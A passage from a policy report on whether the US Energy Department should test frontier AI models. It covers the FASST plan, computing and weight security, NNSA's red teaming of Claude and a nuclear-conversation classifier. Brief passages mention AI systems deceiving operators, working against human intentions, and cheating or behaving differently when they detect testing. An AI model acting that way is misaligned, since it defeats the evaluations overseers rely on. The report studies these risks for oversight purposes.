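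The bill's main provision on dangerous AI was an "AI risk program". DOE would "evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks associated with artificial intelligence systems", consistent with its missions and in consultation with the commerce secretary and four defence, intelligence and homeland security officials. The only specific product that the U.S. Congress text required from this programme was a taxonomy, or classification, of the risks. It had to cover at least an AI system's ability to:

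- generate classified information;
- help generate nuclear weapons information;
- contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security;
- help create malware and other serious cyber threats;
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals;
- act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions.

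This list was broader than the one in Executive Order 14110. The order had asked DOE for tools to assess threats from weapons and threats to infrastructure. The bill added deception and loss of human control, which have little to do with nuclear physics. The bill also listed malware, whereas the order had mentioned cybersecurity in the guidance task it gave to NIST.

The risk programme covered "artificial intelligence systems" in general, with no size threshold, so DOE could have studied a commercial chatbot, a small open-weight model or one of its own models. Elsewhere, the bill defined "frontier AI" to include models with more than a trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and "foundation models" as having at least tens of billions, but the risk section used neither term.

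The bill would have directed DOE to seek partnerships with companies and protect the information they shared, but it would not have required any company to submit a model, hand over test results or delay a release. In practice, DOE would have needed the same kind of voluntary agreements as the institute at NIST.

A smaller House bill from September 2024 authorised $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The bill also called for a risk taxonomy but left its contents to DOE.

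### Was FASST a bid for NIST's role?

FASST can easily look like a rival to the institute at NIST, which was less than a year old when DOE published its roadmap. Axios reported that the Senate bill would "solidify DOE at the center of the federal AI universe". A programme with billions of dollars and a list of AI dangers might well have overshadowed a small testing centre.

But neither bill would have taken work, staff or money away from NIST. The Senate bill amended only one existing law, the one that organises DOE, to give Fu's office a permanent legal basis. The House bill rewrote the part of the 2020 AI law that dealt with DOE's own research. It would also have given NIST more influence over DOE's AI work, by requiring DOE to keep its policies for managing risk in AI projects consistent with NIST's framework and to consult NIST's director on the taxonomy.

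The Senate bill was less clear about where DOE's role ended. One clause directed DOE to develop, within three years, safety capabilities that "may be readily applied across Federal agencies and private entities", so that developers would release open scientific models responsibly. An ambitious energy secretary could have used this clause and the risk programme to build a general testing service. Commerce could have objected, but the bill gave it only a right to be consulted.

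The Senate bill would have given DOE a legal duty to evaluate AI risks, and that duty would have survived the revocation of the order in January 2025. The institute had no law of its own and would have been in a weak position to compete. Testing might therefore have shifted towards DOE over time, even though the bill transferred nothing.

Still, DOE did not act as if it wanted to take over NIST's role. It signed its agreement with NIST on classified testing in the same year that it promoted FASST. In its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, answered DOE's question on red teaming by advising it to work with NIST's AI Safety Institute and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

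FASST was mainly a plan to build scientific AI, though it included some testing. The risk programme in the Senate bill is better evidence that Congress considered giving DOE a larger testing role, but it would have been a second programme alongside NIST's.

### Supporters and sceptics

Manchin argued that the bill would save money and time by using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch", according to Utility Dive. MacKenzie reports in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar argument for the House bill. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, also supported FASST, and its comments ranked it "among the most significant efforts" by the government to realise AI's potential (SIIA, 2024).

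To make the case for FASST, DOE warned in a handout that the government's AI capabilities in some strategic areas "currently lag industry" while foreign adversaries invest heavily (quoted in Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*).

Stevens argued that companies would not build scientific models themselves. He said they were interested but "can't afford to do it". The same companies were spending heavily on AI, so they more likely saw too little profit in scientific models. This made the case for FASST vulnerable, because companies could change their minds as models improved.

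Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST was "arguably the most important AI initiative yet from the Biden administration". But he doubted that DOE's request of $455 million for AI in fiscal year 2025 would achieve much, and thought the programme would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Even the Senate bill's $12 billion would have been at the low end of that range.

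Kaushik also worried that keeping all the government's models trained on classified data at DOE could give adversaries "a single point of attack". Anyone who stole such a model might extract the secrets in it without breaking into the databases they came from. Testing can avoid this problem, because a laboratory can ask a company's model about weapons without training it on classified data.

### What happened to FASST

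Funding was the main obstacle from the start. Dan Reed, who chaired DOE's advisory committee on computing, said in 2023 that under Congress's spending caps, only emergency funding outside the normal budget would work, Taylor reported. Stevens acknowledged in 2024 that the executive order let DOE pursue FASST's goals only with money it already had.

The Senate Appropriations Committee came closest to funding FASST. On August 1, 2024, it unanimously approved a bill with a new $100 million line for AI and machine learning, and expressed support for FASST, according to CRA's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). The $100 million was about 4% of the annual sum in the Manchin–Murkowski bill. The committee also recommended at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science. House appropriators proposed $1.11 billion for the office's computing programme, compared with the Senate's $1.15 billion.

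Neither version became law. Congress funded the rest of fiscal year 2025 with a stopgap measure that mostly continued the previous year's spending, and FASST never received an appropriation of its own. DOE continued to fund AI through existing programmes. For 2025, DOE's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $117.5 million for AI work at ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy research, and $33.5 million for risk management tools at its cybersecurity and emergency office.

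The authorising bills got no further than committee. The House Science Committee approved its version by voice vote before the November election, according to the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*. The Senate Energy Committee approved an amended version of the Manchin–Murkowski bill on November 19.

The amended Senate text dropped the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum funding for research centres and education. It kept the risk programme and added two items to the taxonomy, one on AI systems' vulnerability to data theft and tampering and one on unforeseen risks.

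The senators also added a section on foreign visitors to the laboratories, a subject Barrasso had raised at the 2023 hearing. According to the section, the laboratories had given about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The section would require DOE's counterintelligence office to write a policy for assessing the risk from certain visitors. The only money still authorised in the committee's bill was for checking visitors, and the bill named no sum for FASST.

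The bill went onto the Senate calendar on November 21, and FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) records no action after that. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In the administration's last weeks, DOE reopened the comment period on December 13 through its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024).

FASST ended with the Biden administration. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, replaced FASST and kept its emphasis on scientific models and AI-ready data. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the DOE-led effort by July 2026.

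## Computing power, secure facilities and staff compared

FASST never received funding, but DOE already had fast computers, guarded sites and thousands of scientists, and DOE's supporters could still cite these as reasons to assign frontier AI testing to the department. The strength of these reasons depends on what a test requires. Most tests need a modest number of chips and a few people who are very hard to hire. A smaller number can be run only at a secure site.

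### The laboratories' computers

DOE's three largest machines are El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. In November 2026 they ranked second, third and fourth in the world, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The ranking measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers, the precise arithmetic physicists need for simulations. AI models can use much less precise numbers, often only 8 bits long, and a machine good at one kind of arithmetic may be ordinary at the other. LineShine has no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It led the main list in June 2026 but came fourth on a separate benchmark that allows less precise numbers, according to TOP500 (2026), which compiles the rankings. DOE's machines do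 better on that benchmark and held its top three places in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025).

But many of the AI companies' largest clusters don't appear on these lists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts 37,632 GPUs in Frontier. xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the think tank Federation of American Scientists on expanding the NIST centre. DOE has far more computing power than NIST, but a company wouldn't need DOE's help to run its own model at scale.

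DOE is also buying machines designed with AI in mind:

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status in late 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | AMD MI300A | Running | Classified weapons simulation |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | Running | Open science |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel GPU Max | Running | Open science |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Running | AI for science |
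| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Planned for 2026 | AI for science |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Planned | AI for science |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Planned for 2027–28 | Classified weapons simulation |
| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Planned for 2027–28 | Unclassified research |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes the plans for Argonne, and NNSA (2026) describes those for Los Alamos.

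Commercial models could run on most of these machines, but some machines would need a lot of preparation. AI companies mostly use chips designed by NVIDIA, Google or Amazon. Moving a model to a different chip means adapting and rechecking the software that runs it, and a small error can make the model perform worse without crashing it. In a capability test, that would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Aurora would probably be the hardest to prepare, because few companies have built their systems around its Intel GPUs.

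Lux is a better fit. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) planned it for both training AI models and running them (inference). It came online within a year, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), and entered the world ranking at number 14. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

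Each of Lux's GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so four could just hold a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. At peak, the chip does about 64 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones, so a machine's place on the main ranking, which measures 64-bit performance, is a poor guide to its value for AI. Lux also supports Kubernetes, software that companies use to keep services running continuously. A traditional supercomputer takes jobs from a queue and stops each one at its time limit, which is awkward for a test in which a model works for days and uses other programs.

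Classification complicates the choice of machine. Frontier and Aurora, which are among the easiest for outside researchers to use, are poorly suited to classified tests. El Capitan is suitable, but testing would compete with its weapons work. An isolated machine can't reach the internet, so before an agent test (one in which the model carries out long tasks using software tools), staff would have to copy in every program and web page the model might need.

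### How much computing a test takes

A rough calculation shows how many chips a tester needs:

time = (tasks × repeats × tokens per run × operations per token) ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip)

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight, meaning each weight it uses for that token. Suppose the model has 100 billion active weights, which is a guess because developers of closed models rarely publish this number. It then does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose also that each chip sustains 5 × 10¹³ operations a second.

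A test with 5,000 written questions would take about 4.3 hours on 128 chips. This assumes that the model answers each question ten times, because its answers vary, and uses 10,000 tokens per answer, including its reasoning. The total is 5 × 10⁸ tokens, which requires 10²⁰ operations.

An agent test requires much more computation. If a model attempts 1,000 tasks ten times each and uses 10 million tokens per attempt, the test uses 10¹¹ tokens and requires 2 × 10²² operations. That would take about 36 days on 128 chips or nine days on 512.

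These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The assumed chip speed is 1% of the peak 8-bit speed of a chip in Lux, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. A well-tuned system that handles many conversations at once would run faster, and at 5% of peak the agent test would take about a week on 128 chips. But a model with a trillion active weights would need ten times as many operations, and long conversations add work that the formula leaves out.

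The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate by other researchers that a cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 of the best GPUs. It compares this with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate looks like plenty for question tests. But ten agent tests like the one above would keep 128 GPUs busy for almost a year, so a tester with a few weeks before a model's release would want at least 512.

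Even so, the centre could rent that many chips. The agent test uses about 111,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $330,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Even a small agency could afford that for a few important models a year, and many tests cost the government less because the model runs on the developer's machines.

A full supercomputer would speed up the agent test less than its size suggests, because a model writes its tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt in which the model wrote all 10 million tokens would take 28 hours, although the same formula gives three hours for the whole test on Frontier's GPUs. About 4,000 chips would be enough to run all 10,000 attempts at once at that speed, and any more would sit idle. Attempts that mostly involve reading files would go faster, because a model can read many tokens at once.

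A supercomputer would still matter for some jobs. One is an emergency in which the government has to put several models through long agent tests within days. Another is research that involves training, such as building models with known hidden faults to see whether a test finds them. The use that best fits DOE's strengths is checking answers by simulation. If a model proposed a change to a weapon design, physicists could test the change with their simulation codes on a classified machine, whereas a marking guide would cover only the mistakes its writers had foreseen. The simulations would use 64-bit arithmetic, which El Capitan is very good at.

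DOE would also have to make time available for testing. Its researchers already compete for these computers, and the Genesis Mission has added to the demand. According to DOE, a call for proposals in March 2026 offered $293 million and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October the mission had 297 research projects. DOE could reserve part of a machine for testing, but it would have to give up some of the science it has promised to do. Also, 512 reserved chips at Oak Ridge would differ little from 512 rented ones.

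### Keeping the weights safe

DOE's computing power is therefore a weak reason to move routine tests there. Its secure facilities are a stronger reason, but only when the tester has to hold the model's weights or ask it secret questions.

A tester needs the weights to retrain a model so that it stops refusing, or to study its internal calculations. Secret test questions may also require a copy of the model on a government machine. Each extra copy raises the overall chance of a leak, even if the government site is better guarded than the developer's, because a spy can still attack the developer. The Federation of American Scientists adds that test questions about nuclear weapon design would make the site a more attractive target.

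Weights are also easy to carry. A trillion of them at one byte each would fit on a portable drive, and the developer couldn't take them back after a theft.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, has published a five-level scale for the security of model weights, in which each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Security Level 5 (SL-5) should stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable spy services. These services can recruit insiders, find unknown software flaws and tamper with equipment before it is delivered. Defending against them takes isolated networks, strict physical security, close checks on staff and hardware, and tight limits on how much data can leave.

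Limits on outgoing data suit testing well. The question test in the example above would produce about two gigabytes of text, while the weights of a trillion-weight model fill about 1,000 gigabytes. A site could send the answers out through a slow channel, where copying the weights would take about 500 times as long and give guards more time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the physical checks matter too.

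According to Gladstone AI, a consultancy cited in the Federation's memo, neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. Reaching SL-5 would take new research as well as new buildings.

DOE hasn't publicly shown that any of its sites meets SL-5. It says it has computers for every category of information it handles, up to classified data, but it doesn't rate them on RAND's scale. Approval to hold classified data shows that a site follows the government's rules for that data, but SL-5 requires a judgement that a particular kind of attacker would fail. A weapons laboratory has guards, isolated networks and cleared staff, so it probably starts much closer to SL-5 than NIST does. An AI company would still be entitled to ask for evidence before handing over its weights.

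The company would also need to know which part of the laboratory would hold its model. Oak Ridge and Argonne run their biggest machines for large numbers of outside researchers, so a closed model there would face risks that it would avoid on a classified computer at Livermore.

#### A secure core with DOE capacity

In its memo, the Federation proposes an enlarged centre, CAISI+, inside the Commerce Department. CAISI+ would do the most sensitive work at its own air-gapped SL-5 site, where computers would have no connection to outside networks. It would run less sensitive tests on DOE's computers under a formal partnership.

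This gives DOE a smaller role than its supporters might expect. In the long run, Commerce would host the most valuable weights, and the national laboratories would provide extra chips for tests that need less protection. DOE's secure facilities would matter most in the first six months, when the centre would use NIST's ties with the laboratories to get temporary access to classified computers while it planned its own site.

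The Federation of American Scientists estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff, and its director would advise the President on AI risks. Construction of the secure site would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan. The Federation wanted CAISI+ fully operational by early 2027, and warned that CAISI+ couldn't host model weights at acceptable risk without a secure enough cluster.

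A Commerce site would give the centre control over its own schedule, but the government would have to pay for a second set of guards, isolated networks and cleared administrators when DOE already has its own. Building the SL-5 site on the grounds of a weapons laboratory, with the centre's staff in charge of the tests, might be cheaper and faster, though the Federation doesn't estimate what that would cost.

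DOE's own nuclear testers have used a commercial cloud approved for classified work. Even testing a model on questions about nuclear weapons therefore doesn't always require a DOE computer, though it still requires DOE staff.

### Pay and hiring

Pay is a problem for any government body that wants to hire AI researchers. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. At the 2025 cap of $195,200, that is roughly $390,000 for new PhDs and nearly $1 million or more for senior researchers.

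The cap doesn't apply to staff at the 16 contractor-run laboratories, and a contractor can usually recruit without going through the federal hiring process. DOE still oversees what the contractors pay, since it reimburses them. A laboratory can therefore outbid NIST for a researcher, but it can't come close to the largest offers from industry. If a job involves nuclear secrets, both the laboratory and NIST have to wait for a clearance.

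The centre can narrow the gap with special hiring powers. The Federation's CAISI+ memo recommends direct hiring, retention bonuses and the separate federal pay scales for senior scientists. These would help, but some of the best candidates own shares in AI companies, as the laboratory memo notes. A higher salary doesn't remove that conflict of interest, and a DOE laboratory would face the same problem as NIST.

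People also take government jobs for reasons other than pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many senior industry researchers want more freedom than their employers allow, and some have accepted much lower salaries at universities to get it. A testing body could attract them with important work they are free to publish.

The administration has made that offer harder to believe. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In April the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over as head of the centre. Candidates who know about this might reasonably care more about political interference than about pay. DOE's contractors would offer some distance from politicians, though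 the energy secretary answers to the same President.

### The budgets side by side

In 2026 the centre had about $15 million. According to Transformer, Congress had appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology modernisation fund, spread over two years. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

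DOE spends far more than the testing centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists, operating Oak Ridge's main computing centre costs around $200 million to $300 million a year, and building a standard DOE supercomputing facility costs $400 million to $600 million. The testing centre's whole 2026 budget would cover about three weeks of operations at the Oak Ridge facility. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that DOE announced $159 million in new project awards under the Genesis Mission in October 2026. That is more than ten times the testing centre's budget for the year.

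DOE might be able to pay for frontier testing with a small part of its budget, but nearly all of that money already has a purpose. Congress funds the Oak Ridge machines for science, and a programme manager who diverted some of the money to testing would have to explain what scientific work was not done as a result. A testing unit in DOE would compete with much larger programmes for the attention of the department's leaders, whereas a unit at NIST competes with other small ones.

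The British comparison is more useful because that institute does the same kind of work. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about skill, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but we would expect it if an institute with more testers had more time to look. Bringing CAISI up to the British level would have cost roughly $75 million more a year, much less than DOE spends to run one computing centre.

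### A national laboratory for Commerce

The Federation's laboratory memo proposes a way to get a DOE laboratory's hiring advantages without moving the work to DOE. Commerce would sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, run by an outside organisation. The laboratory would study how AI models behave, develop evaluations, look for security risks and advise on export controls. CAISI would stay in the government and oversee the laboratory.

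A Federation of American Scientists memo describes a prototype and a full version. The prototype would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about the same as the cybersecurity FFRDC that NIST sponsors. The memo's model for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a Defense Department FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Neither version would train industry-sized models from scratch, but evaluating existing models would still take millions of dollars a year in computing, which is consistent with the cost of a handful of agent tests like the one above.

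Setting up the laboratory would be slow. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months from first announcement, and the cybersecurity centre took 17, from April 2013 to September 2014. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, get a White House procurement office to review the plan and choose an operator without conflicts of interest. The sponsoring agreement could last up to five years before renewal. AI companies can release several generations of models in 18 months, so the centre would have to keep testing while the laboratory was being set up.

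Federal rules also require the sponsor to show that existing organisations can't meet the need. DOE's laboratories complicate the proposal because they are FFRDCs too and can work for other agencies. Commerce could in principle pay Livermore or Oak Ridge to build a testing group instead of creating a laboratory. The Federation replies that places such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley have large AI programmes aimed at scientific discovery, while Commerce needs evaluation, standards and trade expertise. That is true of most of their AI work, but it overlooks the red teaming that DOE's laboratories already do. The case for a new laboratory is stronger for standards and general evaluation than for weapons risks, where Commerce would be building a weaker version of what DOE already has.

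The memo also says that concerns about DOE's management of its laboratories led it to increase oversight, which raised new concerns about lost flexibility and micromanagement. The Federation cites a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, itself an FFRDC operator, in which a panel of experts said that the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should achieve and let it decide how. If DOE insisted on approving each step, it would seriously hamper a test that had to finish before a product launch.

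But the complaint is general, and the memo gives no case in which DOE's oversight delayed an AI test. There is also little reason to think Commerce would interfere less. An operator might protect its researchers from day-to-day instructions, but Commerce would control the laboratory's funding and could write limits on publication into the contract.

### Who has the evaluators

DOE has a large workforce, but few of its scientists specialise in testing what a frontier model can do. An evaluator has to give the model suitable tools, prompt it well enough to bring out its full ability, and notice when it is refusing, cheating or behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested. Mistakes in this work may lead an evaluator to report that a model can't do something when it can.

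The centre has the better public record on this point. It is small, but people in Washington widely regard its technical staff as among the strongest in the government, according to Transformer. Its published assessments of the Chinese models also show that its staff have dealt with many of these problems.

DOE has some evaluators too. The department says its red teams work with other agencies on risks from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it doesn't say how many people are on those teams or how much of their time goes to frontier models. Stevens thought FASST would need 2,000 extra staff, which suggests that DOE didn't have many AI specialists to spare. People who train scientific models could learn to evaluate commercial ones, probably faster than an AI evaluator could learn weapons physics, but they would still need time, and DOE plans to use them for other work.

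Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley are near San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, so a testing group there would be well placed to recruit and could offer better salaries. Building such a group alongside the centre would take a few years and add to what the government can do. Transferring the centre's duties to DOE would be riskier, because the centre's evaluators could turn down the move and AI companies would gladly hire them.

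## What the Energy Department has tested, 2024 to 2026

DOE may be short of AI evaluators, but its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, has been red teaming a commercial frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, for nuclear risks since April 2024. This is the best public evidence of what DOE can do as a tester, though most of the results are secret.

### Why nuclear tests are hard to place elsewhere

The law limits who can test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons more than for any other subject, because Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* how this could affect AI developers. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can face prison. The attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure, and the energy secretary can subpoena a developer in order to examine a model's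 output.

What counts as Restricted Data may also depend on how a company releases its model. If the company keeps the model closed and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers could be Restricted Data. But if it publishes the weights and someone can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights might count too, and nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies.

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a model liable even for secrets it had pieced together from public sources. That prediction is bold because their main precedent is the 1979 order against *The Progressive*, which they acknowledge doesn't bind other courts. Still, a developer has reason to be careful even if it doesn't expect to lose in court. The more thorough its staff made a test of a model's nuclear knowledge, the closer they would come to creating Restricted Data themselves, and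 they couldn't check their answers against classified information.

NIST could in principle hire weapons physicists and build secure rooms for them, but it would need DOE clearances for the staff and would recruit mostly from DOE's own laboratories. It would probably create a smaller copy of a group that already exists. Biology and hacking are different, because universities and companies employ many experts in both.

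### The October 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden made the nuclear assignment explicit in October 2024 in a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The memorandum told NIST's institute to test for risks including chemical, biological and cyber risks, but left nuclear risks to DOE, as the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) pointed out.

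The text, published by the White House (2024), gave DOE 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk. DOE was to act mainly through NNSA, which would need to:

- run both secret and open tests, using Restricted Data and classified information about threats;
- write automated tests and update them regularly;
- build an interface through which human experts could red-team a model;
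- set up the technical and legal means to move models into its facilities quickly and securely, including companies' closed models.

The last of these tasks may have been the hardest. Even an agency with excellent questions can't test a model before its release if lawyers take six months to decide who is responsible for the weights.

DOE also had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model at the right classification level. The 30-day limit was demanding for the testers, but it did not include the time needed to get the model approved and installed. DOE was to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that might bring out more dangerous abilities.

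DOE had to share its results with NIST's institute within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as secrecy rules allowed. It also had to send the President a report at least once a year, advising whether any problems needed fixing and whether the testing methods were good enough.

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The first report was due in July 2025. It is not public, but DOE may still have delivered it, because it would have gone to President Trump's national security adviser. Trump left the memorandum in force for more than a year after revoking Executive Order 14110.

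In June 2026, Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the new memorandum's public text, DOE must help plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range for national security uses, apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, and work with willing companies to protect their models from theft and copying. The work with companies may include joint red-team exercises. The public text doesn't require DOE to test models for nuclear risk, and it makes the NSA and the director of national intelligence responsible for standard test methods.

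A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain the nuclear assignment. NNSA can also continue without that assignment, because its nuclear mission comes from Congress and the new memorandum doesn't change agencies' legal powers. The 30-day target, the yearly report and the duty to share results with the testing centre have disappeared, at least from public view. Therefore, no public presidential order now supports DOE's description of NNSA as the government's nuclear tester.

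The Department of Energy's 2024 *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce offers some continuity. The departments agreed that DOE would lead nuclear and radiological evaluations, both classified and unclassified, and brief cleared Commerce staff on the classified results. Commerce would negotiate access to companies' models for both departments, and DOE would do its best to find computer time when Commerce asked for it. The agreement runs for five years, but it isn't legally binding, provides no money and lets either side leave with 30 days' notice. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which DOE and ten of its laboratories joined, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. These arrangements meant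 the testing centre could draw on DOE's experts while each department kept its own work.

### Red teaming Claude

NNSA had started testing six months before Biden signed the memorandum. Its pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Among other things, the testers wanted to know whether people could misuse the models to develop nuclear weapons.

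The work took place in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in one before. The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. This kind of setup prevents the developer's uncleared staff from seeing secret questions, and a developer may prefer it to giving its model's weights to a weapons laboratory.

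Anthropic later explained that NNSA's own staff did the red teaming, which lasted about a year. Wendin Smith, who led NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That is hard to dispute as far as nuclear knowledge goes, but outsiders can't judge how well NNSA's team brought out the model's full ability.

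Anthropic disclosed the names of the models and the dates of the pilot, but none of the findings. The public doesn't know how many people took part, what they asked, or whether Claude gave them anything useful to a weapons designer. Anthropic said it planned to share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but NNSA could presumably disclose how many models it has tested without aiding weapons development.

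The pilot also came too late to affect the decision to release either model. Both were already on the market when NNSA tested them, and in November 2024 it was still testing one that Anthropic had introduced in June. The tests could still improve the safeguards on later models. Testing before release, at the speed the memorandum demanded, would have been much harder.

The pilot shows that DOE could win a developer's cooperation by itself. It started before the agreement that put Commerce in charge of negotiating access, and before Anthropic signed a testing agreement with NIST's institute in August 2024. But Anthropic is only one company, and it was unusually keen on government testing.

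### The nuclear classifier

The pilot's most visible product was a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. This AI system separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine and policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

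The two sides had to build it without showing each other everything they knew. NNSA couldn't reveal secrets to the company, and Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations. They solved this in several steps, according to Anthropic:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.
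2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using examples from NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the system and repeated the cycle.

The classifier may be the most useful thing in DOE's record. NNSA turned secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances could build and run. A conventional test report would have stayed classified, whereas a classifier can screen ordinary users' conversations every day.

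#### What the test figures can establish

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

A score of zero false positives (harmless prompts wrongly flagged) sounds better than it is, because the test was small. If the true false-positive rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* harmless prompts is

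(1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose half of 300 prompts were harmless. If the true false-positive rate were 2%, a tester would still see no false positives in those 150 prompts about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 2%.

The published percentages suggest that there were fewer than 150 harmless prompts. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were worrying,

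0.962 = 0.948h + (1 − h),

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. Of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been worrying and only 80 harmless. With 80 harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single mistake.

The detection rate is better supported. The classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 worrying prompts, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 91% and 97%. But someone who wants to hide their purpose won't necessarily write prompts of this kind. Anthropic also has not made clear whether it calculated the figures on prompts it had used to adjust the system. If it did, they may be too favourable.

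Small error rates matter here because real attempts to get weapons secrets are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were worrying, a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Reviewers could still handle that number, but they couldn't treat an alarm as proof of bad intent.

#### Use on real conversations

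Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were less clear-cut than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. Anthropic then used a second tool to summarise several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these were harmless.

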